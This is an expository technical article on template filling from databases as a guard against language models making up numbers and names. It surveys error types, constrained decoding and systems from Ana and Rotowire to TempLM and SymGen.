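# Filling model-written templates from a database to prevent made-up values

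## How made-up values get into structured output, and what filling from a database changes

Filling model-written templates from a database is a way to produce reports, charts and data records with a language model without letting the model write the numbers and names in them. The model writes the wording or structure and leaves marked gaps, and ordinary code fills each gap with a value from a trusted source. The method addresses the known tendency of language models to make up values. For example, a model summarising a company's accounts may write a revenue figure that appears nowhere in them, in a sentence that reads just like the correct ones around it.

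*Structured output* is output that a program can read, such as a chart specification, a report with fixed fields, or a record in JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values. The *data store* is the trusted source of values, which can be a database, a JSON document, or a set of temporary tables that a system builds for one request. A *template* is an answer with its wording or structure in place but some or all of its values missing. A *placeholder* marks each gap and names the field or query result that belongs there. The *filling step* is the code that replaces placeholders with values. It is deterministic, so the same template and data always give the same text. The comparison case is *free-form generation*, in which the model writes every value itself, with or without the data in its prompt.

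### How a model gets a number wrong

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Copying a number from the prompt works the same way. The correct digits are usually by far the most probable continuation, but the number isn't transferred directly, as it is when someone copies a spreadsheet cell.

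Models also split numbers into tokens in ways that have little to do with arithmetic. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Cutting from the left in threes turns 4812350 into 481, 235 and 0. Swapping the 1 and the 2 gives 4821350, which becomes 482, 135 and 0. The digits give almost no sign that the second number is wrong, whereas the neighbouring letters and grammar around a misspelling favour the correct word.

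Models rarely miscopy numbers on short tasks. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts miscopied numbers in samples of 100 answers to maths problems with enlarged numbers. GPT-4o made no such errors, and the worst of the nine models, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, made four at the hardest level.

Models are much less likely to copy a long list of values exactly than a short one. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave eleven open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals, each with some 28 digits, and asked for Python code containing all of them exactly. About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were complete, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were. Probability explains part of this decline. If a model copies each item correctly with probability $q$, it copies $N$ items correctly with probability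 $q^N$, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time per item copies all 100 items correctly in about 90% of attempts and all 500 in about 61%. The measured decline was much steeper than any fixed $q$ would give. Haque and colleagues attribute it to the model having no counter to record which items it has already written, so that it must work out its position again at every token from a growing stretch of near-identical text.

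These results probably overstate the problem for a typical business report. The numbers were unusually long, the validator counted a rounded value as missing, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a cap on output length may account for some of the missing items. But models also cut lists short in ordinary use. *HYVE* (Tan, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a line chart of 778 exchange rates. GPT-4.1 wrote only 40 to 120 points, which reduced three years of movement to a few straight segments.

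A model may also make up a value that the data doesn't contain. If a form has a field for a western region's revenue but the data has no such region, the model is likely to write a plausible number because the text so far calls for one. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns that a model will always try to follow the supplied schema and may hallucinate values when the input is unrelated to it. The guide requires every field to be present in the output, though a developer can allow `null` for a field that has no value.

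### What a schema guarantees

A *schema* specifies an output's required fields and their types. Since 2024 the standard way to enforce one has been *constrained decoding*, which restricts the model's choice of each token so that the output must fit the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with a schema whose only field, `value`, is a number. The software converts the schema into a grammar. After every token, it finds which tokens the grammar accepts next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, the grammar accepts an opening brace at the start but not halfway through the field name. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, GPT-4o's outputs conformed 93% of the time with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added.

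In a number field, the grammar accepts any number, so it allows both 4812350 and 4821350, and the model's probabilities still determine which one is written. A developer can add a minimum and a maximum, which would catch a revenue of -3 but not two swapped digits. Even if the developer permitted only the stored figures, the model could still put the South's figure in the North's field.

The measurements agree with this reasoning. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks and found that constrained decoding raised every model to full schema validity. It also corrected some values, mostly prices that a model had written as text instead of numbers. One task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and constrained decoding did not fix this because the schema required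 only at least one call. Another model made both calls but filled the body of the email with the numerals 1 to 5. That answer got full marks because the scoring checked only that the parameter was present.

In a larger test, *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from supplied text into JSON. GPT-5.4 conformed to the schema in 99.97% of cases, but 82.5% of its values were exactly right. Exact matching is strict, and gives "United States" zero when the reference answer is "American". The same model scored 88.7% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. Some errors were clearly substantive. For example, one model returned a product's target age as 25 to 35 years when the meeting transcript gave 15 to 35. For three models tested on meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by between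 −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Extracting facts from prose is harder than copying them from a table, so these error rates do not transfer directly to database reports.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same separation for function calls. Adding the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points where Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls. It raised the validity of Qwen3-8B's calls by 15.5 points, but their accuracy by only 5.5. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) uses the term "wrong answer, valid schema" for output that fits the format but is incorrect, and adds that a rigid format can make small models worse by leaving no room for intermediate steps.

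### One table, two regions

Take a table with two rows: revenue of 4,812,350 for the North and 3,967,120 for the South. A user asks for a short summary.

In free-form generation, the model might write "Revenue in the North was 4,821,350" when the database has 4,812,350. The figure is off by 9,000 but looks normal. With a template, the model can't swap the digits because it writes a placeholder instead: `Revenue in the North was {{ north.revenue }}.` The double braces mark the placeholder. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) borrows this notation from web development templates. The filling step follows the path in the braces to the row for the North and the column for revenue, reads 4812350, adds the commas and writes the result into the sentence.

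The model could still have written `{{ south.revenue }}` there. The filling step would then have looked up that field and printed "Revenue in the North was 3,967,120." That statement is false, but it would pass a check that every number in the finished text occurs somewhere in the data, because 3,967,120 is the South's actual revenue.

The summary will probably also mention the gap between the regions, 845,230, which is not in the table. Code can compute it from an expression inside the placeholder, such as `{{ north.revenue - south.revenue }}`, or from a database query. Otherwise the model must do the subtraction itself, which is free-form generation again for that one value. A strong model will usually get this right. Still, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) links some of the arithmetic errors of GPT-5 and other models to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 apparently makes more errors when a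 number's length isn't a multiple of three, as with seven-digit revenues. The link is tentative, since models with one token per digit misaligned their columns more often overall.

### The errors, and which of them filling removes

Researchers usually call all of this hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover anything incorrect, contradictory or ungrounded. That is too broad for judging template systems, because a swapped digit and a wrong placeholder need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish six errors.

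| Error | Meaning | With North and South | After filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated value | A number, name or identifier that the data neither contains nor implies | 4,821,350 for the North | Ruled out, on two conditions |
| Wrong-reference error | A placeholder names an existing but unintended field | The South's 3,967,120 in the sentence about the North | Remains |
| Query error | A query runs but does not compute what the user asked for | The user wants the total, the query takes the average: 4,389,735 | Remains |
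| Misplacement | A correct value sits under the wrong record or at the wrong level | The South's complete record, nested under the North | Remains if the model arranges the records |
| Omission | Something the answer needed is missing | No mention of the South | Partly removed |
| False surrounding wording | True values in an untrue sentence | "The South outsold the North", followed by both correct figures | Remains |

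Misplacement and wrong-reference errors can produce identical text, but they occur at different steps. A wrong reference fetches the wrong value, while misplacement puts the right value in the wrong position. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student from Class 1 whose record ends up under Class 2 with the name and grade intact. Filling removes only one cause of omission. Code that inserts a whole column will include all 778 points if the query selects them, but it can't supply a fact that has no placeholder in the template.

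The guarantee against made-up values holds only if the database is correct and the model writes no values of its own. If a clerk entered 4,821,350 by mistake, every report that uses that value will repeat the error. The second condition is hard to enforce. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues let the model mix placeholders with ordinary prose drawn from the data, and that prose can contain figures. Software can reject any template with digits outside the placeholders, but this check would miss phrases such as "nearly five million" and "about a fifth more". The model can also introduce values through the queries it writes. For example, a query that converts revenue to euros using an exchange rate from the model's memory will run without an error, but its result is only as reliable as the rate.

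Constrained decoding is more useful for references than for values. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) describes restricting a reference to a list of candidate paths, so the model cannot name a field that does not exist. The model can still pick the wrong existing field. One of OpenAI's 2024 examples lets the model pick columns from a fixed list that includes `shipped_at`, `delivered_at` and `expected_delivery_date`, which it could easily confuse when writing a report on late orders.

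### Where the systems differ

Designers of these systems have to decide whether to put the values in the prompt. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues include all the data, so the model can word a sentence to fit the North being ahead, but it can also copy a figure straight into the text. Tan and colleagues include the schema and a selection of the entries. *FACTS* (2025), a system for summarising tables, builds its prompts around the schema, from which the model writes queries and then a template. A model given only the schema has no figures to miscopy, but it has to choose some of the wording without the values. If it writes "The North led by" and the North is behind, the filled sentence will report a negative lead. The template can avoid this with a condition that picks the wording once the values are known.

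Either developers or the model must write the query. If developers fix the lookups in advance, as with a plain field name, the model has no query to get wrong, but the answer is limited to what the developers foresaw. A model that writes SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can produce totals, differences and filtered lists on demand, but it can get the query wrong. Tan and colleagues consider accurate SQL still difficult for models in open-ended settings, so they limit the task to tables built from a single request and put the exact schema and tailored examples in the prompt.

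Filling in values from a database does not control which facts a summary includes. In most of these systems the model chooses them, so a summary can mislead even when every figure is accurate, for example by reporting the North's revenue and leaving out the South's. A program or a person can instead choose the claims before the model writes anything.

Some placeholders cannot be filled. If a template asks for `{{ west.revenue }}` and the data has no West, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues print "undefined", and if the whole template cannot be processed, they replace the text with a notice that it is not available. This is ugly, but the reader can see that something failed. Sending the template back to the model for repair requires another call. Dropping the sentence gives a cleaner page but hides the failure. The filling code itself can cause the worst outcome. In SQL, a sum over no matching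 rows returns an empty value, and if the code prints this as 0, the reader will think the West sold nothing.

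## Hand-written templates and the neural generators that replaced them, 1983 to 2022

Programs that turn a database into prose are decades older than large language models. In the early ones, ordinary code copied or calculated every figure, so made-up values were hardly a concern. Kukich (1983), in *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator*, described Ana, a program that wrote the opening paragraphs of a daily stock market report from a database of Dow Jones quotes. In its report for 12 January 1983, the Dow "declined slightly, finishing the day at 1083.61, off 0.18 points".

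Ana worked in four stages. A conventional program did the arithmetic and produced facts, such as the day's high, low and close. Then 120 hand-written rules turned the facts into messages. For example, if the Dow closed up although more stocks fell than rose, a rule added the message that the market was mixed. Another 16 rules grouped the messages into paragraphs and put them in order. The last stage used 109 rules and a 519-entry dictionary, with phrases taken from real stock reports, to choose a phrase for each message and join the phrases into sentences. The four stages took just over three minutes on a computer of the time.

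The same report includes the phrase "surrendered a 16.28 gain" about the Dow, but that figure isn't in the half-hourly prices. Code calculated it before any sentence was written, by subtracting the previous day's close of 1083.79 from the 2.30 pm level of 1100.07. An expression inside a placeholder can similarly compute the difference between the North's revenue and the South's.

Researchers came to divide the work of generating text into deciding what to say, then how to say it. According to Reiter's *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, almost all applied systems of the mid-1990s performed three tasks: choosing and arranging the information, planning the sentences, and making each sentence grammatical. Sentence planning includes merging "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" into one sentence. Reiter and Dale's *Building applied natural language generation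 systems* divided the same work into six tasks. In such a system, a developer can read and correct the fact-selection rules without changing the wording.

However, this approach took a lot of labour. Kukich estimated that a stock report needs about forty kinds of message, but Ana had six. Each new subject needed a new generator, which could reuse only about a quarter of the code. Most of the time went into working out which kinds of message a subject required, and Kukich expected that the technique would not be economical for a while.

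### What a template guarantees

Reiter thought fill-in-the-blank templates were simpler and took fewer resources than full grammatical processing when a system needs only a few types of sentence. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, give an example from football: `$player scored for $team in the $minute minute.` The dollar signs mark placeholders, which the system fills from a record to produce a sentence such as "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute."

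The developer has full control over this sentence. The player, team and minute can come only from the record, and the grammar is right every time, as long as the code turns 4 into "4th". But the developer also has to foresee every case. If the database lists own goals with other goals, the same template will produce a false sentence from three correct values, crediting a defender with a goal for his own team when he scored against it.

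A match report that uses this template for every goal soon becomes monotonous. Gatt and Krahmer list two alternatives: "For Barcelona, Ivan Rakitic scored in minute four" and "Barcelona player Ivan Rakitic scored after four minutes." Someone has to write each variant, and good rules for choosing between them are hard to write. Templates suit short, standardised texts much better. In March 2014 the Los Angeles Times used one to report a small earthquake near Beverly Hills within three minutes, before any other newspaper.

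### Slot tokens in dialogue systems

Researchers moved to neural networks, which learn to write from examples, mainly because hand-written templates were monotonous and laborious. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) found in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that hand-written systems were robust but tedious to talk to and hard to extend to many subjects. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) add in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* that networks trained directly on pairs of data and text need less annotation.

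With many of these networks, code still filled in the values. Wen and colleagues built a system that told users about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. Crowd workers wrote about 5,000 replies for each subject, and the researchers replaced names, addresses and similar values in them with placeholders called *slot tokens*. This replacement is called *delexicalisation*. *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives an example in which "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant" becomes "I am looking for a FOOD restaurant".

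The network trained on the delexicalised replies. To answer a user, the system gave the network the type of reply and the slots to mention. The network then wrote a sentence one token at a time, with slot tokens where values belonged. A component called a gate tracked which slots the sentence had yet to cover. The system produced 20 candidates and ranked them, with a heavy penalty for missing or repeated slots. Code then replaced the slot tokens with the values for the restaurant or hotel.

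Wen and colleagues measured a slot error rate, $(p+q)/N$, where $p$ is the number of missing slots, $q$ the number of redundant ones and $N$ the number requested. Their long-standing hand-written generator made no such errors. The best network had a rate of 0.46% for restaurants and 0.41% for hotels, while a similar network without gates had 1.79% and 1.93%. But the best network's wording was much closer to people's than the hand-written generator's was. On BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references, the network scored 73 out of 100 for restaurants and the hand-written generator scored 45.

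The slot error rate doesn't count mistakes in yes-or-no slots, such as whether a restaurant admits children. There is no value to restore in these slots, so the network must write "does not allow kids" itself. Wen and colleagues report that these slots had often caused errors in their earlier system.

Delexicalisation also causes awkward wording if the network doesn't receive the values. *Natural Language Generation in Dialogue using Lexicalized and Delexicalized Data* (Sharma, He and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "Super Ramen serves pizza food". The network had learned a pattern that works for "Chinese" and "Indian", but its input didn't include the value "pizza". When a user had no preference, the system asked about a "dontcare restaurant". Sharma and colleagues added the values to the network's input but kept slot tokens in its output. On one set of restaurant dialogues, the average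 human rating rose from 3.50 to 3.84 out of 5.

In some languages, a database value can't always be copied into a template unchanged. In Czech, for example, a name's ending changes with its role in the sentence, so the filling step has to pick the right form. *Neural Generation for Czech* (2019) used a small language model to choose the form, and the model did significantly better than simpler methods.

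### Rotowire and copy mechanisms

Wen and colleagues' replies covered about two slots each. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, set a harder task called Rotowire. It pairs about 4,900 professionally written summaries of NBA games with each game's statistics. The summaries average 337 words, and a game has 628 records. Each record has a name, a type and a value, such as Russell Westbrook, points, 50. The network received all the records and wrote the whole summary, so it selected, ordered and worded the facts in a single process. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues later reused Rotowire for prompted language models.

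A summary can share many phrases with a human one and still get the score wrong, so Wiseman and colleagues also trained a program to check facts. It pairs the names and numbers in each sentence, predicts what each number measures, and looks up the result in the records. It should extract Howard, points, 23 from "Dwight Howard scored 23 points". Precision is the share of extracted facts that match a record. Other measures compare the choice and order of facts with those in the human summary. The checker is imperfect, since even the human summaries had a precision of only about 92%.

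Wiseman and colleagues gave their networks a *copy mechanism*, which lets a network point at an input value instead of choosing the number from its vocabulary. In the best version, the network first computes the probability $p_c$ that the next word is a copy. It then computes one distribution over the records and another over its vocabulary, and combines them:

$$p(y) = p_c \, p_{\text{copy}}(y) + (1 - p_c) \, p_{\text{gen}}(y)$$

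Suppose the text so far is "Dwight Howard scored" and the copying probability $p_c$ is 0.9. If the network assigns 0.7 of that probability to Howard's 23 points and 0.2 to his 17 rebounds, then 23 gets a probability of 0.63 from copying and 17 gets 0.18. Generating from the vocabulary may add a little probability to each.

A copied value can't have swapped digits, but it can come from the wrong record, which is a wrong-reference error. The network can also generate a number from its vocabulary instead of copying one. The finished text contains only the number, whereas a placeholder names the field that supplies the value.

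The training data made it harder for the network to learn which record to copy, because nobody had marked which record each number in the human-written summaries came from. The training procedure inferred the source by matching values. In one game Rodney McGruder had five rebounds and five assists, so if a summary has a 5 in a sentence about him, training rewards the network for copying either record.

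For comparison, Wiseman and colleagues wrote a simple template with an opening sentence about the result, one sentence for each of the top six scorers, and a closing sentence. On the test games, it compared with the best network as follows:

| Measure | Template | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts that match the records | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Matching facts per summary | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Share of the human writer's facts included | 64.7% | 27.2% |
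| Share of its own facts that the human writer also chose | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The template's text was far more accurate, but the network's read more like a sportswriter's. Neither system selected facts well. The template covered most of what the human writers mentioned, but largely because it listed so many statistics.

The template's 99.3% score also leaves out a made-up claim. Its closing sentence always gives the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls as the next opponents, because the researchers adapted a typical ending and left those names in. This must be wrong for nearly every game, but it doesn't affect the score because the records contain no future fixtures.

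The networks' errors were easier to spot. One summary gave both the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets a record of 38 wins and 26 losses, and said that the Rockets "out-rebound the Rockets". Human raters didn't rate the template. They found 1.48 contradicted facts per sentence in the best network's summaries, though they also found 0.70 per sentence in summaries written by people.

The training texts are partly to blame. According to *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020), about 40% of the content of Rotowire summaries doesn't correspond directly to any record. A network trained to imitate them learns to add details it can't get from the records. The test may also have been too easy, since *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) found games with two summaries, one in the training data and the other in the test or validation data.

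Researchers soon restored part of the old separation between choosing content and writing text. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) introduced a network that explicitly plans the content before generating the text. The plan makes the choice of facts easier to inspect, but a network still generates the sentences.

Templates also did reasonably well in two public competitions. The E2E challenge asked for restaurant descriptions based on fields such as name, food and price range. Dušek and colleagues compared 62 systems from 17 institutions. *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (2021) notes that the ten best systems on automatic measures all learned from data. When people judged the texts, most template systems still did poorly, but two beat many of the trained systems. In the WebNLG challenge, people rated the quality of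 a template system with added grammar rules above that of the eight other entrants. BLEU and similar measures compare a text with particular human wordings, so they probably undervalue templates.

### TempLM: a language model that writes templates in advance

By 2022 researchers could take a *pretrained* model, which had already learned general language from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on a few examples of the task. In *TempLM*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022) used one such model, BART, to produce a fixed set of templates in six steps.

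1. Fine-tune BART on pairs of data and text, so that it can describe a restaurant from its fields.
2. Group the inputs. For the E2E restaurants, each combination of fields forms a group, which gives 109 groups.
3. Have BART write descriptions for each group, including for new combinations of existing values, and replace the values with placeholders. "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant" becomes "[name] is a [food] restaurant".
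4. Test each template by filling it with other inputs from its group. BART computes how probable each filled text is, and the program keeps the five templates per group with the best average.
5. Repair weak passages. The program removes words that suit only some inputs, and a second BART model proposes replacements, which may be placeholders, that work across several inputs at once.
6. To describe a new restaurant, fill every template in the matching group and print the text that BART considers most probable.

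BART's descriptions are easier to turn into templates than human ones. People may write a rating of "3 out of 5" as "3 stars" or "average", and a program that searches for the exact value will miss these and leave them in the template. BART's most probable output varies less in its wording. The fourth step catches many of the values that remain, because a template that still contains "Aromi" will describe every other restaurant incorrectly and get a low average score.

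When the system runs, BART ranks filled texts and chooses between alternative forms, such as "a" and "an". It doesn't write new text, so a person can read all the templates beforehand. There were about 500 templates for the restaurants.

Zhang and colleagues first trained on 1,090 of the 42,000 available examples. They counted statements that contradicted the input or added to it, using a list of known phrasings, so the counts are probably too low. On the E2E test set, which has 630 inputs, BART averaged 6.0 errors and TempLM averaged none. A version that made templates directly from the human texts averaged 46.7. TempLM's BLEU score was 61.5, and BART's was 66.2.

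They also wrote 54 inputs with unfamiliar names, such as a McDonald's in Central Park near a Subway. BART's output was unfaithful in 83.3% of these cases and TempLM's in none. BART often mixed up the fields, and in one case described Central Park as a restaurant serving Thai food. In others it replaced the given area with "city centre", a phrase from its training data. TempLM's filling step inserts unfamiliar names the same way as familiar ones.

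The 83.3% applies to a small model trained on little data, and it doesn't show how current models would do. Even then, more data removed most of the difference on ordinary inputs. With all 42,000 examples, BART also made no detected errors on the test set, and its lead in BLEU grew to 67.1 against 57.4. Zhang and colleagues didn't report testing this better-trained BART on the unfamiliar names.

With the full training data, the automatic check also counted more omission errors for TempLM (507) than for BART (111). The check overstates omissions because it misses some paraphrases, and the E2E task doesn't require every field, but the gap is large. In the smaller experiment, about 5% of the templates still contained a fixed value. None of these caused a detected error, but a strict guarantee against made-up values would require someone to find and correct them.

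Writing good templates by hand proved difficult. For a second dataset, of invented biographies, Zhang and colleagues asked ten volunteers from a computer science department to write templates for biographies of either writers or spies. Each volunteer produced about eleven in half an hour, typically after reading only 5 to 20 of the roughly 200 examples. On writers, the volunteers' templates averaged 51.3 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning to the human texts. Pooling the templates from all five volunteers assigned to writers raised the score to 54.0, and TempLM reached 58.8. TempLM also did better than the volunteers on spies, though BART scored higher than both.

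TempLM therefore saves much of the work of writing templates, but it needs example texts and fine-tuning for each kind of report. That is practical for restaurant listings, where the same fields recur thousands of times. It doesn't help when a user asks for a kind of report that nobody has written before.

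## Prompted models write references instead of values, 2023 to 2024

By late 2023, large general-purpose models could write a template for data they had not been trained on, given only an instruction and no fine-tuning. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues published this approach in November 2023 as *symbolically grounded generation*, or SymGen. They suggest that it works because the models' training data included plenty of template code.

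SymGen writes a new template for every request. Each template only has to suit one basketball game or one company, so its wording can depend on the values, whereas a TempLM template has to suit any restaurant with the same fields. But a person could read TempLM's 500 or so templates beforehand, which isn't possible with SymGen's.

### How SymGen works

The program converts the data to JSON and puts all of it in the prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to write references in place of values, with an example that replaces "was born in Ohio" with `was born in {{ data.place_of_birth }}`. The notation comes from Jinja, a template language that Python programmers use for web pages. A parser then looks up each reference in the model's text in the JSON and inserts the value.

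Formally, the data is a set of $n$ fields with their values, $d = \{(f_i, v_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the model's vocabulary and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of fields. An ordinary response is a sequence of tokens from $\mathcal{V}$. A symbolic response $\tilde{y}$ can contain fields as well:

$$\tilde{y} \in (\mathcal{V} \cup \mathcal{F})^*$$

The asterisk stands for a sequence of any length. For the table of two regions, $\tilde{y}$ might be the words "Revenue in the North was" followed by the field `north.revenue`. The filling step replaces each field $f_j$ in $\tilde{y}$ with its value $v_j$ and leaves the words unchanged.

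This definition allows any mixture of words and fields, including a response with no fields. The prompt includes an instruction to use references whenever possible, but no software enforces it. Even the worked example in one prompt, a summary of a Miami Heat win, gives the day, the arena and a player's hamstring injury in plain words instead of references.

Field names affected how well SymGen worked. It did poorly on the Rotowire basketball data when most of the data was in numbered lists, where a reference might read `data.box_scores[1][5]`. To write that correctly, the model has to match the right player to number 1 and the right statistic to number 5. So Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reorganised the data to make a reference read `data.box_score.shabazz_napier.fgm`, where `fgm` stands for field goals made. They think including the player's name helps the model work out the right field.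 A company whose database has columns called `c17` and `c18` would probably need to rename them before using SymGen.

SymGen has two variants. In *direct* SymGen, the model writes the text with references in one step. In *indirect* SymGen, it first writes an ordinary text with all the numbers included, then rewrites it with references in response to a second prompt. The indirect variant needs about twice as many tokens, but the numbers appear in the model's draft as it generates the text about them. GPT-3.5 couldn't follow the two steps reliably and often wrote references in the first draft, so the indirect tests used only GPT-4.

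The basketball data has each team's points per quarter but not its half-time score, so the placeholder has to calculate it. If the Atlanta Hawks scored 28 and 14 in the first two quarters, the model can write `{{ data.home_line.pts_qtr1 + data.home_line.pts_qtr2 }}` and the parser prints 42. A reader can inspect the inputs and the operation in the template, which makes some mistakes visible. In one output, the model had written `+ 1` after several values for no good reason.

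### Text quality and broken references

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues first checked whether text written with references was worse than free-form text from the same model with the same data in its prompt. They used 364 invented people from the SynthBio dataset, with about 19 fields each, and 100 Rotowire games, with about 644 fields each. All the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from June 2023, so the scores in this and the following experiments are weak evidence about current models.

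The table gives BLEU scores against human-approved reference texts. Some prompts included worked examples and some didn't.

| Task | Model | Examples in prompt | Free-form | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 31.15 | 26.64 | – |
| SynthBio | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 30.98 | 32.43 | – |
| SynthBio | GPT-4 | 0 | 30.08 | 33.31 | 35.02 |
| SynthBio | GPT-4 | 2 | 32.43 | 36.83 | 37.56 |
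| Rotowire | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 5.87 | 5.07 | – |
| Rotowire | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12.26 | 9.10 | – |
| Rotowire | GPT-4 | 0 | 4.94 | 2.24 | 4.66 |
| Rotowire | GPT-4 | 1 | 9.11 | 7.02 | 8.29 |

On the short biographies, references mostly raised the score, possibly because they insert each value in its stored wording, which the reference texts tend to share. On the basketball games, which have far more fields and need some knowledge of the sport, references lowered the score every time, though the indirect variant came close to free-form generation. TempLM had reached 40.30 BLEU after fine-tuning on the full SynthBio training set. GPT-4 scored only slightly lower, at 37.56, with two examples and no training.

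Between 0 and 4% of outputs, depending on the model and prompt, had at least one reference that failed to render and came out as "undefined". Complete failures, where a notice replaced the whole text, were rarer. The highest rate was 2 texts out of 100, for indirect GPT-4 on Rotowire with one example.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write that examples tend to reduce these errors, but their figures are mixed. One example cut GPT-3.5's error rate on Rotowire from 4% to zero. On SynthBio, two examples raised it from 0.28% to 3.30%, and GPT-4's rates also rose. This is probably because one of the examples shows more elaborate expressions, such as splitting a list of mountains at the commas and taking the third, which break more easily than a plain field name.

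The indirect variant produced more errors than the direct one in the settings with examples. A draft in ordinary prose may contain a phrase that no field matches, and the model then has to insert a reference into a sentence that wasn't written to hold one.

### Whether the references were right

A reference can render perfectly and still name the wrong field. To measure this, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took 20 Rotowire games and had three of their own team judge every reference in context. For a text with $m$ references, the accuracy is

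$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\hat{f}_j = f_j]$$

where $\hat{f}_j$ is the field that the model named, $f_j$ is the field that the sentence called for, and the bracket counts 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. This is stricter than checking the printed number, because a reference to the wrong field counts as an error even if both fields hold the same value.

The judges made 9,068 annotations and agreed 97.8% of the time. Direct SymGen's references were right in 99.77% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4, which is very good for data with hundreds of fields per game. Still, if errors were independent, a report with 50 references would contain at least one wrong one about 11% of the time at GPT-3.5's rate and 21% at GPT-4's.

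The comparison was a program that searched the finished text for each field's value and linked every occurrence to that field. It was right only 35.40% of the time on GPT-3.5's texts and 46.10% on GPT-4's, because small numbers recur throughout a box score. Simple text matching therefore can't reliably recover the sources afterwards, but references may not have to come first. A better program could use the surrounding words, and indirect SymGen, which the accuracy test didn't cover, adds its references to a finished draft.

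### Whether the text was more accurate

Neither BLEU nor reference accuracy shows whether SymGen's texts contained fewer false statements than free-form ones. Two smaller experiments come closer to that question.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested whether a model would follow the data when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. They collected facts on 167 well-known scientists who lived between 1800 and 2000, then made altered copies in which half or all of the facts, apart from name, age and gender, were replaced with values from other scientists. In one altered obituary, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer is a pharmacist who was the son of Lord Byron and died in Vienna.

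GPT-3.5 wrote an obituary from each record both with and without references. There were no human-written obituaries to compare them with, so GPT-3.5 read each obituary and answered a question about every fact, such as where the person was born. A program compared the answers with the record.

| Answers that exactly matched the record | Free-form | Direct SymGen |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, no examples in the prompt | 69.05% | 71.83% |
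| All questions, two examples | 79.34% | 78.61% |
| Answered questions only, no examples | 80.35% | 84.07% |
| Answered questions only, two examples | 83.95% | 84.28% |

SymGen was 2.78 points ahead without examples and 0.73 points behind with them. The lower half of the table leaves out questions that GPT-3.5 answered with "Unknown", an answer it gave slightly more often with SymGen. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues infer that SymGen's obituaries included slightly less information but that a larger share of it was correct.

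That reading is plausible, but the measure is crude. An answer could fail to match because the obituary was wrong, because GPT-3.5 misread it, or because the wording differed, as with "Norwegian" for "Norway". Counting wording differences as mismatches probably favours SymGen, since it prints the stored wording. Even with references, about 16% of the answers didn't match the record.

The other experiment had 32 questions about company finances, such as how Netflix's book value compares with that of ASML, a maker of chip equipment. The prompts contained an average of about 128 fields of company data. One of the researchers judged whether each answer was acceptable, and accepted a correct conclusion even if the reasoning was wrong.

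GPT-3.5 did much worse with references. Its acceptable answers fell from 30 of 32 questions to 21 without examples, and from 29 to 22 with three examples. Without examples, GPT-4 had 30 acceptable answers in free form, 28 with direct SymGen and 29 with indirect SymGen. With examples, it had 28, 28 and 30. Differences of one or two questions mean very little, so GPT-4 did about equally well with or without references.

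One of GPT-3.5's two main failures came on questions that asked which company had the highest figure. It wrote correct references to all the figures and then named the wrong company. In a free-form answer, the model can compare the numbers it has just written. A template has only field names there, so the model has to go back to the JSON for each value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also think the references made the comparison harder.

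Most of the other failures came from one field, `50DayMovingAverage`. In Jinja, a name that follows a dot can't begin with a digit, so this field needs brackets and quotation marks, as in `data.TSLA['50DayMovingAverage']`. The three-example prompt showed the correct form, but the models still sometimes got it wrong, and a single mistake kept the whole answer from rendering. Constrained decoding could prevent this mistake because it is a syntax error.

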